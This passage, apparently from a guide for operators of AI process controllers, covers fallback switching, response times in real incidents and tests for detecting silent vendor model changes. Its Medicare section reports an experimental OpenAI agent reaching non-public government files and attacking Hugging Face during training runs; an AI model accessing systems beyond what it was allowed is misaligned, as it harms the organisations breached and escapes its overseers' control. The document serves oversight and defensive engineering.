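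The system's later history is hard to follow. Google reported average energy savings of about 30% after nine months of autonomous control. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports that overhead such as cooling added 9% to the energy its computers used in 2025, but it does not mention AI control of cooling, so it does not show whether the 2018 system is still running. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) still treats an older Google result as the industry's best-known benchmark, a cut of up to 40% in cooling energy reported in 2016. It cautions that such figures are not always comparable.

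More is known about a successor, which Luo and colleagues from Google, DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane tested for three months each at a university's cooling plant and a mixed-use building. Rule-based control was the default, and the AI took over only after someone flipped a switch at the site. Control returned to the rules automatically if the AI broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce any permitted action. Staff at either company could also disconnect the AI. A person then had to flip the switch again to resume AI control.

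The AI used 9% less energy than the rules in one trial and 13% less in the other. A false alarm that switches the plant to the rules therefore raises its energy use by about 10 to 15% until the AI resumes control. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the trials as live field experiments, not as a broad, lasting rollout.

### Choosing the thresholds

CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below a required standard of performance or safety. They also want operators to include the AI's new ways of failing, and the steps for bypassing or replacing it, in their existing safety procedures and incident plans. The guidance gives no figures, so each operator has to work out its own thresholds. (The operator also needs the right to disable the vendor's AI features, which is a matter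 for the contract.)

The building trials show that setting limits on an AI controller is difficult even for people who know the plant. Luo and colleagues had to turn the facility managers' knowledge into 59 constraints on the AI's commands and 24 on the resulting measurements. Some constraints conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action, so control returned to the rule-based controller although the model was not at fault. Others were so tight that the rule-based controller broke them too. The engineers found several of these mistakes by comparing the actions the two controllers proposed, then relaxed the constraints. An operator can make the same comparison in shadow mode, before a badly chosen threshold can interrupt the process.

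### Human approval or automatic switching

CISA and its partners advise keeping a human in the loop. For AI systems that change the control logic itself, they also suggest requiring a person to step in at points defined by safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state. They expect people to add context that the AI lacks and to maintain their own skills by taking part.

Google moved in the opposite direction because its data-centre staff said that carrying out the AI's recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The earlier version of its cooling system only made recommendations, and MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of around 40% in the cooling systems concerned. At one decision every five minutes, a person would have to approve 288 a day, which would take nearly five hours at a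 minute each. That person would probably stop reading the recommendations long before the end of a shift. If the water company's scheduler produces one schedule an hour, staff have only 24 a day to approve, which is much more realistic.

When the monitor raises an alarm, the choice between switching to the fallback automatically and waiting for staff to decide depends on the cost of a false switch and the cost of waiting. Suppose 1 alarm in 100 is real, an overflow costs $100,000, and waiting allows one real fault in ten to become an overflow. Waiting then costs an average of $100 per alarm. If a false switch costs $50 in extra electricity, switching automatically costs about $50 per alarm, so it is cheaper even though 99 of every 100 switches are unnecessary. If the only available response is a shutdown that costs $2,000, asking a person first is cheaper. The cut-off near the overflow limit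 is still automatic, because an alarm there is much more likely to be real and staff have no time to discuss it.

A good fallback therefore makes automatic switching more acceptable. The case for human judgement is stronger when returning control to the AI, because there is rarely any hurry and reconnecting a faulty model would repeat the problem. Luo and colleagues' arrangement, in which the AI could lose control automatically but only a person could restore it, is consistent with this reasoning. However, it also prolongs the effects of false alarms. If a brief false alarm at 2 a.m. on Saturday disconnects the scheduler and nobody reviews it until 8 a.m. on Monday, the tank runs on its fallback for 54 hours. The company should include that time when it estimates the effect of a false handover.

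### How fallbacks fail

An operator may use its fallback so rarely that nobody notices when the settings become out of date. Suppose the water company set its fallback years ago to start the pumps at 2.0 m, when peak demand was 7 cubic metres a minute. With every pump running, the tank lost only 0.9 m over the evening peak and stayed above 1.0 m. At today's peak of 8 cubic metres a minute, the tank would fall from 2.0 m to below 1.0 m after 100 minutes. A hardware inspection would not reveal the problem, because nothing in the fallback has broken.

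The building trials had some protection against this. The engineers tuned the rule-based controller beforehand and had it run the plant on alternate days to compare it with the AI. An operator who isn't making such a comparison could still run on the fallback one day in thirty. If the fallback uses 10 to 15% more energy, as in those trials, this adds 0.3 to 0.5% to monthly energy use.

Changing controllers can itself disturb the process. Luo and colleagues excluded two hours of data after each handover so that one controller's effects would not distort the next one's results. They also did not allow a chiller to be switched on and off more than once every two hours. A fallback that follows the same rule may take over just after the AI has switched off a chiller it needs, and have to wait to restart it. At the tank, the scheduler might be running two pumps slowly when the fallback starts all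 of them at full speed, sending a pressure surge through the pipes. Control engineers avoid such jumps by having the standby controller track the current settings, so that it can start from them and change them gradually. The gradual change takes time, so the monitor has to trigger the switch early enough to allow for it.

Staff who rely on AI can lose the skills they need for manual operation. A shift supervisor who has not started a pump by hand for three years may not remember the order of the steps. Written procedures help, but staff can keep the skill only by using it, for example by running a tank manually for one shift a month.

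Fallbacks that work well one at a time can fail when many are needed at once. Suppose the company uses the same vendor's scheduler at 40 tanks and a bad update affects all of them on the same morning. One supervisor who needs 15 minutes per tank would take ten hours to deal with them, which makes manual operation unrealistic. Automatic handover is much faster, but the 40 fallbacks may start all their pumps within a few minutes and overload the power supply or draw down a shared main. The company should test the handover for the whole network, stagger the pump starts, and make sure that the fallbacks do not depend on the same vendor's software.

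An attacker may want the fallback to take over. Al-Eryani points out that anyone who can push the process close to the switching point can force the switch, however good the monitor is. An attacker can therefore do harm without tampering with the AI if the fallback is tolerable for an hour but ruinous for a week.

When a vendor hosts the model, the fault may be that no answer arrives. The fallback then has to run on site and start when an expected command is missing, because a disconnected model cannot send a signal to trigger it. The tank's controller could keep following the last schedule for ten minutes after a new one was due, then switch to the fallback. The timer belongs in the company's own equipment, because a monitor on the vendor's servers could be cut off along with the model. The controller must also check the time on each schedule and reject old ones. Otherwise, a schedule delayed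 by the broken link could arrive an hour later and restart pumps that the fallback had just stopped.

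## How long detection and containment have taken in real incidents

The response times in the water company's plan are estimates, and few organisations publish real ones for comparison. Four recent incidents left unusually detailed records. Three involved AI, although none of that AI controlled a physical process. The fourth, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, did not involve AI but is a good example of a vendor sending the same bad file to many operators at once.

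### The four timelines

On 18 November 2025, a faulty data file for Cloudflare's bot-detection model brought down much of the network that carries traffic to its customers' websites. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, made some answers worse. The table shows the longest of these, which sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the Medicare case, an experimental OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance.

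Times are in UTC for Cloudflare and CrowdStrike and in Australian Eastern Standard Time for the Medicare portal.

| | Cloudflare | Anthropic | CrowdStrike | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 11:28 on 18 November 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 04:09 on 19 July 2024 | 4–5 a.m. on 19 June 2026 |
| First alarm | 11:31 | User reports in early August; investigation from late August | Not stated | By 12 August at OpenAI; 11 September at Services Australia |
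| Correct diagnosis | 13:37 | By 4 September | By 05:27 | 15 September |
| Containment | 14:30 | From 4 September; complete by 18 September | 05:27 at CrowdStrike; later on each crashed computer | Protective work under way by 14 September |
| Recovery | 17:06 | By 18 September | About 99% of computers by 29 July | Minister asked for the data to move to a newer site |
| First to notice | An automated test | Users | Not stated | OpenAI, in a review of old records |
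| Slowest step | Diagnosis | Detection | Recovery | Detection |

### Cloudflare: three minutes to detect, two hours to diagnose

Cloudflare uses a model to score how likely each website request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file listing the traits, or features, to consider, which a database query regenerates every few minutes. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to the database's permissions at 11:05 made the query return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed the new file past the software's limit of 200. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed when it loaded the file, and visitors to customers' websites got error pages.

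An automated test detected the Cloudflare outage three minutes after the first errors, and engineers began investigating one minute later. Outsiders could see the failures almost as early. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, which sells network monitoring, dates the first failures to about 11:30.

It then took the engineers just over two hours to find the cause. Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, so at first each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers suspected an attack, which seemed more likely when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, coincidentally went down too. After identifying the file, they needed another 53 minutes to stop the system producing bad copies and distribute an earlier version. The detection-to-containment latency was 2 hours 59 minutes. A water tank with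 a time budget of 33 minutes would have overflowed well before the engineers found the cause.

Faster detection could have saved three minutes at most. Checking the number of features before the file went out would probably have prevented the outage, and Cloudflare now plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users. The software could also have rejected the oversized file and kept using the previous one, much as a pump controller can hold its last safe command. Better logs might have shortened the diagnosis, since the error message Cloudflare published contains no reference to the file or the bot-detection model.

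Cloudflare's engineers reduced the damage at 13:05, 32 minutes before they identified the cause, by switching two services to an older version of the traffic software that the fault affected less. This was 94 minutes after the alarm. They had noticed the alarm within a minute, so the delay came from deciding what to do. The water company's allowance of 15 minutes to notice an alarm and decide is realistic only if staff already know which switch to use.

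The older software kept running on the bad file but gave every request a score of zero, so any customer who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many genuine visitors. Cloudflare's timeline doesn't separately record when anyone noticed this. Without the crashes on the newer software, the fault might have gone unnoticed for much longer. A customer who recorded the scores could have spotted it without access to the model's internals, because real traffic doesn't produce a zero for every visitor.

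Most customers also could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel to change their settings, because the login page depended on a service that had failed. Logging in became difficult again for about 50 minutes after the main fix, when a backlog of login attempts overloaded the system. An operator that can disconnect a vendor's product only through the vendor's website may therefore be unable to do so when the vendor's systems fail.

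Cloudflare's monitoring also slowed the network's responses. Its debugging tools automatically attached extra information to each unexpected error, and there were so many errors that this took up computing power the network needed.

### Anthropic: a month of slightly worse answers

A crash is much easier to detect than a small loss of quality. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that, from 5 August, the company's system sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The fault initially affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system distributed traffic made it more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

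Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. It began to roll out a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and most of that time passed before it recognised the problem.

Anthropic ran evaluations throughout this period, but they did not detect the problem. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and admits that it relied too heavily on noisy tests. A rough calculation shows how hard such a fault is to detect. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of test questions correctly, and every misrouted answer is wrong. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the score falls to about 89.3%, and the test would need about 7,000 questions for that drop to be twice the typical sampling error. If 16% are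 misrouted, about 20 questions would be enough. The real fault did not spoil every answer it affected, so real tests would have needed more questions.

Some customers were better placed than Anthropic to notice the problem. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted, and some would have had many. Such a cluster is hard to see in an average over all requests, but it might show clearly in one customer's records. Anthropic's privacy rules also restricted which conversations its engineers could read, whereas an operator can generally read its own conversations.

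The second fault began on 25 August, when some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters and some computer code contained obvious errors. This fault should have been easier to catch, since a simple output check could have flagged the stray characters, but Anthropic took until 2 September to identify the problem and reverse the change responsible. The company has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

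The third fault was a bug in the compiler, the software that translates the model's code into instructions for the chips. It sometimes made the model discard the most probable next word. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed it, thinking the underlying cause was fixed. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were on. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but they sensibly reversed the change there anyway, since reverting had little downside and did not require a complete diagnosis.

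Of these incidents, this is the one that better monitoring would most clearly have shortened. Anthropic has developed more sensitive evaluations, which it plans to run continuously on the systems that serve its customers. It also wants users to keep reporting problems, which is reasonable because users noticed this one first.

Anthropic also listed the routing fault as resolved before the fix was fully deployed. The developer Willison (2025) quoted a status notice on 9 September that gave the fault's end date as 4 September. According to Anthropic's later report, the fix did not finish reaching the company's own platform and Google Cloud until 16 September, and Amazon's Bedrock service until 18 September. The fault affected very few requests on Google Cloud and Bedrock, at most 0.18% on Bedrock. Still, a customer who relied on the notice to reconnect a model would have done so before the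 fix was complete, and running a few tests of its own first would have been safer.

### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes to withdraw, days to repair

CrowdStrike's software protects computers against attack and regularly downloads small files describing suspicious behaviour to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released one of these files at 04:09 on 19 July 2024, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the file had crashed more than eight million devices by then.

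CrowdStrike had contained the fault at 05:27 in the sense that no more computers would receive the bad file, but the file was still on operators' computers. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave manual instructions for computers that kept crashing before they could download the corrected version. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97% of Windows computers were back online on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July, nearly eleven days after the release. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the 29 July figure is close to full recovery.

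Better monitoring by the operators would have made little difference, because the first sign of trouble was the crash itself, and by then it was too late to refuse the file. Computers that were switched off throughout those 78 minutes were unaffected, so any operator able to hold back new files for two hours would have avoided the incident. CrowdStrike let customers stay one or two versions behind on its main software, but that setting did not cover these files.

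CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by releasing the file in stages. If it had sent the file to 1% of computers first and watched for crashes before continuing, about 80,000 computers would have crashed instead of eight million. The company later promised to stage its releases and give customers more control over when and where these files are installed.

The company had become too confident because it had stress-tested this type of file in March and four earlier files of the same type had worked. A bug in the checking program then let the faulty one through. A water company that uses the same scheduler at 40 tanks could guard against this by accepting each update at one tank at least a day before accepting it at the others. A crash would show within a day, though some faults, such as Anthropic's, take longer.

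The CrowdStrike file did not affect Mac or Linux computers, so an operator whose fallback controller ran on Linux would still have had it.

### The Medicare portal: 83 days before the operator heard

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model by giving it research questions. During one of these tasks, early on 19 June in Australia (still 18 June in the United States), the AI agent gained access to the Medicare portal. Services Australia had not installed the agent.

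Nobody noticed the Medicare incident when it happened. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI began searching its records for other organisations that might be affected. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to tell Services Australia.

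OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, using an address for public tip-offs. The agency had a 24-hour security centre, but staff found the message only during a daily check of that inbox at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, more than 35 hours later. They began to verify it on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials were not informed until nine days after the e-mail.

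The harm seems to have been small, but a more harmful agent could have gone unnoticed for just as long. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records or kept access to the portal, so its activity probably ended without anyone having to contain it. In September, Services Australia worked to secure the portal against future intrusions.

OpenAI might have discovered the access in June if it had monitored its training and evaluation runs while they were in progress. It already had the records, and its later review covered billions of those runs. Reviewing records afterwards is also expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that by early October, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents and had notified more than 100 organisations.

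It is less clear whether Services Australia could have detected the agent on its own. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the parliamentary inquiry that the breach might not have been discovered without the company's e-mail. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that in November the government published its review's 18 recommendations but not the findings. Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the portal's logs contained a usable warning.

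No monitor could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its e-mail. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, and that it now thinks it is better to give early notice with partial information. Operators can shorten the time between receiving a warning and reading it. If the water company's vendor sends a warning about the scheduler at night, it should go to the control room rather than to an inbox that someone opens once a day.

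### Limits of this evidence

These incidents are a poor guide to how quickly an operator could contain a faulty AI controller in a power station or waterworks. Cloudflare could replace a file across its whole network within minutes, but physical equipment takes time to respond because pumps have to slow down and valves have to close. The effects of a tank overflow can also remain after the controller is fixed, whereas a website that has been down for three hours works normally once it is back. Few public timelines exist for incidents involving AI that controls physical equipment, and an operator that has never reviewed where its AI can affect the process may not even record one as an AI incident.

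Security surveys cover many more organisations, but they measure how quickly operators detect and contain intrusions. SANS, which sells security training, and Dragos, which sells OT monitoring products, both publish such figures, counting the delay from when an attacker gets in. A scheduler can fail without an attacker, and drift has no moment of entry to count from, so an average for intrusions is not a sound estimate for model faults. SANS and Dragos also stand to gain when operators decide they need to detect problems faster.

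Published incidents are not a representative sample either. Cloudflare, Anthropic and CrowdStrike had failures that large numbers of customers could see, so they could hardly have kept quiet. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share as much technical detail as it did in its report. The most exact times in the Medicare case became public only because a senator asked for the documents. Operators rarely publish reports on faults they catch within ten minutes, and they can't report faults that nobody notices. The real range of response times is therefore probably wider at both ends than these four cases suggest.

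The starting times are also less certain than they look. Cloudflare's account gives the start of the failures as 11:20 in one place and 11:28 in another, which makes the detection delay either 11 minutes or 3. The delay would be 26 minutes if measured from the database change at 11:05, before any customer was affected. Anthropic's report dates the change that exposed the compiler bug to 25 August in one passage and 26 August in another. Organisations usually work out the onset afterwards from logs and can choose a starting point that makes their detection look fast.

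The water company can avoid much of this uncertainty by defining the onset before an incident, for example as the moment the scheduler issues the first schedule that would take the water above 3.5 m. Its records should give separate times, all from the same clock, for the alarm, the diagnosis, the disconnection and the first gauge reading that confirms the level has stopped rising.

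## Detecting that a vendor has changed its model

Three of the four incidents in the previous section began with a change on the vendor's side, without customers' involvement. A hosted model can change in the same way. The vendor may replace the model behind the water company's scheduler without changing the scheduler's name or web address. The company can detect this with a replay test, which repeatedly gives the model the same set of inputs and compares its answers over time.

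### How a hosted model can change

The vendor can retrain the model and release the new weights under the old name. It can store the weights less precisely (quantisation), which saves memory but slightly alters the answers. It can send some requests to a smaller model at busy times, rewrite the hidden instructions that accompany every request, or add a filter that blocks certain answers. New chips or software can alter the results even if the weights stay the same. The vendor can also retire the model and redirect its name to a successor.

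*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists most of these causes. It cites xAI's chatbot Grok, whose users on the social network X received a version with modified instructions three times in 2025. Two of these incidents were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the hosting company Together AI began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The company announced the change in its public changelog, but software that used the old name would have kept receiving answers without an error. At the tank, an error would be safer than a redirect, because the fallback controller takes over when a schedule is missing but not when an untested model supplies a plausible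 one.

### What version pinning fixes

An operator pins a version by requesting a specific release, often one with a date in its name, instead of the vendor's latest. Vendors of language models typically allow this. The table gives a judgement of how much pinning helps, though what a pinned version covers depends on the vendor's terms.

| Change | Does pinning prevent it? |
|---|---|
| New weights under the same name | Yes, if the vendor honours the pin |
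| Compression | Only if the pin also covers the precision of the weights |
| Routing to another model | It should, but faults and dishonest vendors can defeat it |
| Hidden instructions and filters | Often not, because they are separate from the weights |
| Hardware and software | No |
| Retirement | No, it only postpones the change |

The log-probability study found no detectable change in OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025. In the same months, it found three suspected changes in deepseek-chat-v3-0324 as hosted by Fireworks AI, although that name also contains a date.

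A pinned version also expires. According to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a commentary from 2023, OpenAI then maintained its dated versions for only a few months and required developers to update regularly. The water company should look up the retirement date of its own version and test the successor well before then. (Whether the vendor has to announce other changes depends on the contract and the law, which a later section covers.)

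### How to run a replay test

The company first chooses the inputs. Most can come from ordinary days, but some should cover situations where a bad schedule would do the most harm, such as storms or evenings when the tank starts low. Each input has to contain everything the model uses. If the vendor's software looks up today's electricity price, the schedule will change with the price, so the company needs a test mode that accepts a fixed price.

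Next, the company records a baseline by sending each input several times, at different hours over a week or two, to learn how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Language models choose words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at zero temperature the answers can vary, because the other requests a server processes at the same moment slightly affect the calculation.

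The company also has to define what counts as a disagreement. It might treat two schedules as the same if they use the same pumps and the start times differ by less than five minutes. For written answers, it can compare the decisions and ignore the wording.

It then replays the inputs on a schedule, using the same account, address and settings as for real requests, and keeps the answers from reaching the pumps. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor among the questions practitioners have not settled. For the scheduler, the choice depends on how long the company could tolerate a changed model and how much it is willing to pay.

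If disagreements exceed the threshold, the company runs the test again, checks that its own software has not changed, reads the vendor's changelog and asks the vendor whether the model has changed. Control-room staff can approve schedules by hand in the meantime. Once the company has confirmed the change, it can accept the new model after testing it in shadow mode, return to an older version if the vendor still offers one, or disconnect the scheduler and use the fallback. If the company accepts the new model, it needs to record a new baseline, or every later replay will raise the same alarm.

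### A worked case with 700 inputs

Suppose the scheduler normally disagrees with its baseline on 1% of inputs, and the company wants to detect a rise to 3%. It wants a 90% chance of detecting the change in one replay and accepts a false alarm in one replay out of a thousand. With p₀ as the normal rate and p₁ as the changed rate, the normal approximation gives the number of inputs as

n = [(3.09 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.28 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

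The 3.09 comes from the one-in-a-thousand false-alarm rate and the 1.28 from the 90% detection rate. With disagreement rates of 0.01 and 0.03, the result is about 690 inputs, rounded here to 700. The company would expect 7 disagreements on a normal day and 21 after the change.

The approximation is slightly optimistic for such small counts. An exact calculation gives an alarm threshold of 17 disagreements, at which a test with 700 inputs detects the change 84% of the time. With 825 inputs and a threshold of 19, the detection rate reaches 90%.

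The estimate of the normal rate also has to be accurate. If the true rate is 1.5%, the same threshold of 17 gives a false alarm about once a month instead of once in nearly three years. Detecting a change in a noisier model takes far more inputs, about 4,500 for a rise from 10% to 12%.

A daily replay can take up to a day to detect a change, and another day each time it misses the change. That is far longer than the tank's time budget, so a replay test cannot replace output checks and a trusted gauge. The company could detect large changes sooner by sending about 30 inputs an hour, which would cost about the same as 700 a day. An alarm set at five disagreements in an hour would go off falsely about once in ten years. If half the answers had changed, the alarm would almost certainly go off within an hour. To find smaller changes, the company could add up the hourly results with a CUSUM rule.

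A conventional predictive model is easier to test because its answers are usually repeatable, so one unexplained difference is enough to reveal a change. If the change affects 3% of answers, a test of 100 inputs has a 95% chance of producing at least one affected answer.

### The ChatGPT study of 2023 and its critics

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of the numbers were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 had also stopped writing out the reasoning it was asked for, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

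An earlier version of the study used only 500 prime numbers, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy on them had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* then tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. It concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost ability.

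The March version scored 84% on the mixed set, well above guessing, which seems to contradict the critics. The difference probably comes from the choice of numbers. The critics left out composites with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5 and were easy to recognise as composite. Replay tests have the same problem, because the choice of inputs can make a small change look like a collapse.

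Whether a model has lost an ability or only behaves differently matters less to an operator than to someone measuring the model's skill. In the study's programming test, the June version of GPT-4 added text around its code, and the researchers counted this as a failure without checking whether the code was correct. The critics reasonably objected to this as a measure of programming skill, but a control system that expected only code would still have failed. Willison (2023), who also doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, thought the lack of release notes might be the bigger problem.

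The two versions had different labels, so the study did not test whether anyone could detect an unannounced change. *ChatLog* (2023) came closer to a replay test by asking ChatGPT questions from 21 benchmarks every day or every month.

### Tests that need only the model's answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare two sets of answers statistically in *Model Equality Testing*. In their main experiments, they gave 25 prompts to a trusted copy of a model and to an altered copy, and collected an average of 10 answers per prompt from each, or 250 answers per copy. Their test counts the positions where two answers contain the same token. If answers from different copies match less often than answers from the same copy, the copies probably differ.

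At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected compressed or watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time. It always detected a switch to a different model, except within Meta's Llama family, where the detection rate could drop to about 75%. Using prompts taken from Wikipedia, it could also detect that a model had been retrained on computer code, so a fixed set of prompts can reveal changes the vendor made for an unrelated purpose.

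In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services that hosted Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not receive the results before publication. An operator can run the same test on a proprietary model with the vendor's earlier answers as the trusted collection.

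Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that when only a fifth of the answers came from a compressed model, the test's detection rate fell to about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. Ordinary benchmark scores were also little help, since one large Llama model scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test before compression and 77.8% after it. Cai and colleagues also compared answers from several services with answers from their own copies of the models, with random word choice switched off. Across 100 questions, the answers never matched exactly, so an operator cannot treat every difference in wording as a change of model.

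Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues need far fewer queries because they look for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two next words. At zero temperature, an unchanged model may return either word, but a tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, after which the model nearly always returns the same one. If the tie is exact, an unchanged model has a 1 in 4 chance of giving three identical answers in a row on one prompt, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so on all of five such prompts. Fifteen short queries can therefore provide strong evidence of a change.

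The method compares how often each word appears in new answers with how often it appeared in 50 earlier answers to the same prompt. In laboratory tests, it scored 0.90 for telling changed models from unchanged ones (0.5 is chance), with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next-best method that used only answers scored 0.61 at that price. The researchers then checked 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A changelog directly confirmed only one of these, the Mistral redirect. They could not find suitable prompts for about a fifth of the 131 services they searched, and two services hid the first words of the model's output, which the method needs.

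### Tests that need log probabilities

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it produces one. Some vendors return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. These values reveal small changes to the model that would rarely alter the chosen token.

The log-probability study prompted models with only the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. On a benchmark of small changes to five models, this method scored 0.915, and hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year. Model Equality Testing scored 0.670 and would cost $146 a year, while a test of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878 and would cost $332 a year.

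The researchers also checked 189 commercial services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. No vendor confirmed any of these changes, so the method's false-alarm rate in real use is unknown. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius said that it made changes regularly. The method compared each set of 24 hourly readings with the previous 24, so an alarm could come many hours after a change.

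A vendor can make this method impossible by withholding the probabilities. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors, returned them. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive.

### Audits aimed at dishonest sellers

Some newer tests check whether a seller charges for one model but supplies a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. It audited three and found inconsistent behaviour and, in some cases, evidence that the seller had misrepresented the model.

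*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that is meant to ignore honest settings changes. With a sample size of 80, it flagged 78% of switches to another model and only 8% of small temperature changes. It also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model was set to reason for much more or less time. That is a drawback in a fraud test, but an operator would want to know about such a change.

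Many audits require more access than a vendor's customer has. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that works without log probabilities from the vendor, but the auditor must run a copy of the advertised model. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test that typically compares each answer with 100 answers from a local copy. These methods suit models with public weights, but the water company cannot get a copy of its vendor's scheduler.

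| Method | What it requires | Answers per check |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the operator's own inputs | Answers only | About 700 in the worked case |
| Model Equality Testing | Answers only, with an earlier or trusted collection | 250 |
| Nearly tied prompts | Answers only, at a very low temperature | 15 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities from the vendor | 10 in the benchmark, 24 in service |
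| *API-TAIL* | Answers and a copy of the model's weights | Depends on how many answers come from the substitute |

The cheaper methods show that something has changed but not whether the pump schedules are worse. Both the nearly tied prompts and the full replay use only the model's answers, so the company could run the prompts every hour and the replay whenever they indicate a change.

### What a replay test can miss

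Suppose only 14 of the 700 inputs describe storms, and an update changes 30% of storm schedules and nothing else. The company would expect about 11 disagreements, well below its threshold of 17, and would probably miss the change. If it tested 100 storm inputs separately, it would expect about 30 disagreements, compared with about one if the model had not changed. Counting disagreements separately for each dangerous situation is therefore worth the extra queries.

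The cost depends mostly on the length of the inputs. If each input contains 2,000 tokens and each answer 500, 700 inputs a day cost $8.40, or about $3,000 a year, at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. A water company can afford this, particularly if 40 tanks use the same model. Volunteers and researchers have less money. One public project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

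The replayed requests may also go to different servers from the real ones. During Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, a replay from an unaffected account could have missed the problem. A dishonest vendor could recognise the repeated inputs and send only those to the original model. The company can make this harder by varying when it replays the requests and adding recent real inputs to the set, after recording a baseline for them.

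An update can be better on average and still harm a particular operator. In July 2023, OpenAI staff acknowledged that GPT-4 had improved on most measures but might have become worse at some tasks, according to a Genetic Literacy Project reprint of a Scientific American article. Similarly, a new pump scheduler might save all the vendor's customers 5% on electricity by pumping later in the day. But a water company using it would have less water in its tank when the evening peak begins, and homes uphill might lose pressure. A replay test would detect the different schedules, but the company would still have to check them against its own safety limits, not the vendor's average.

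### Checking a model on site

If the model runs on the operator's own hardware, the operator can check the file itself. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns the file into a short string of characters, and changing even one bit of the file will almost certainly change the string. The operator records this hash when it accepts the model, then recalculates it each time the software starts and at regular intervals. The check needs no test inputs and produces almost no false alarms. If the software loads the model only when the hashes match, an altered file never controls the pumps.

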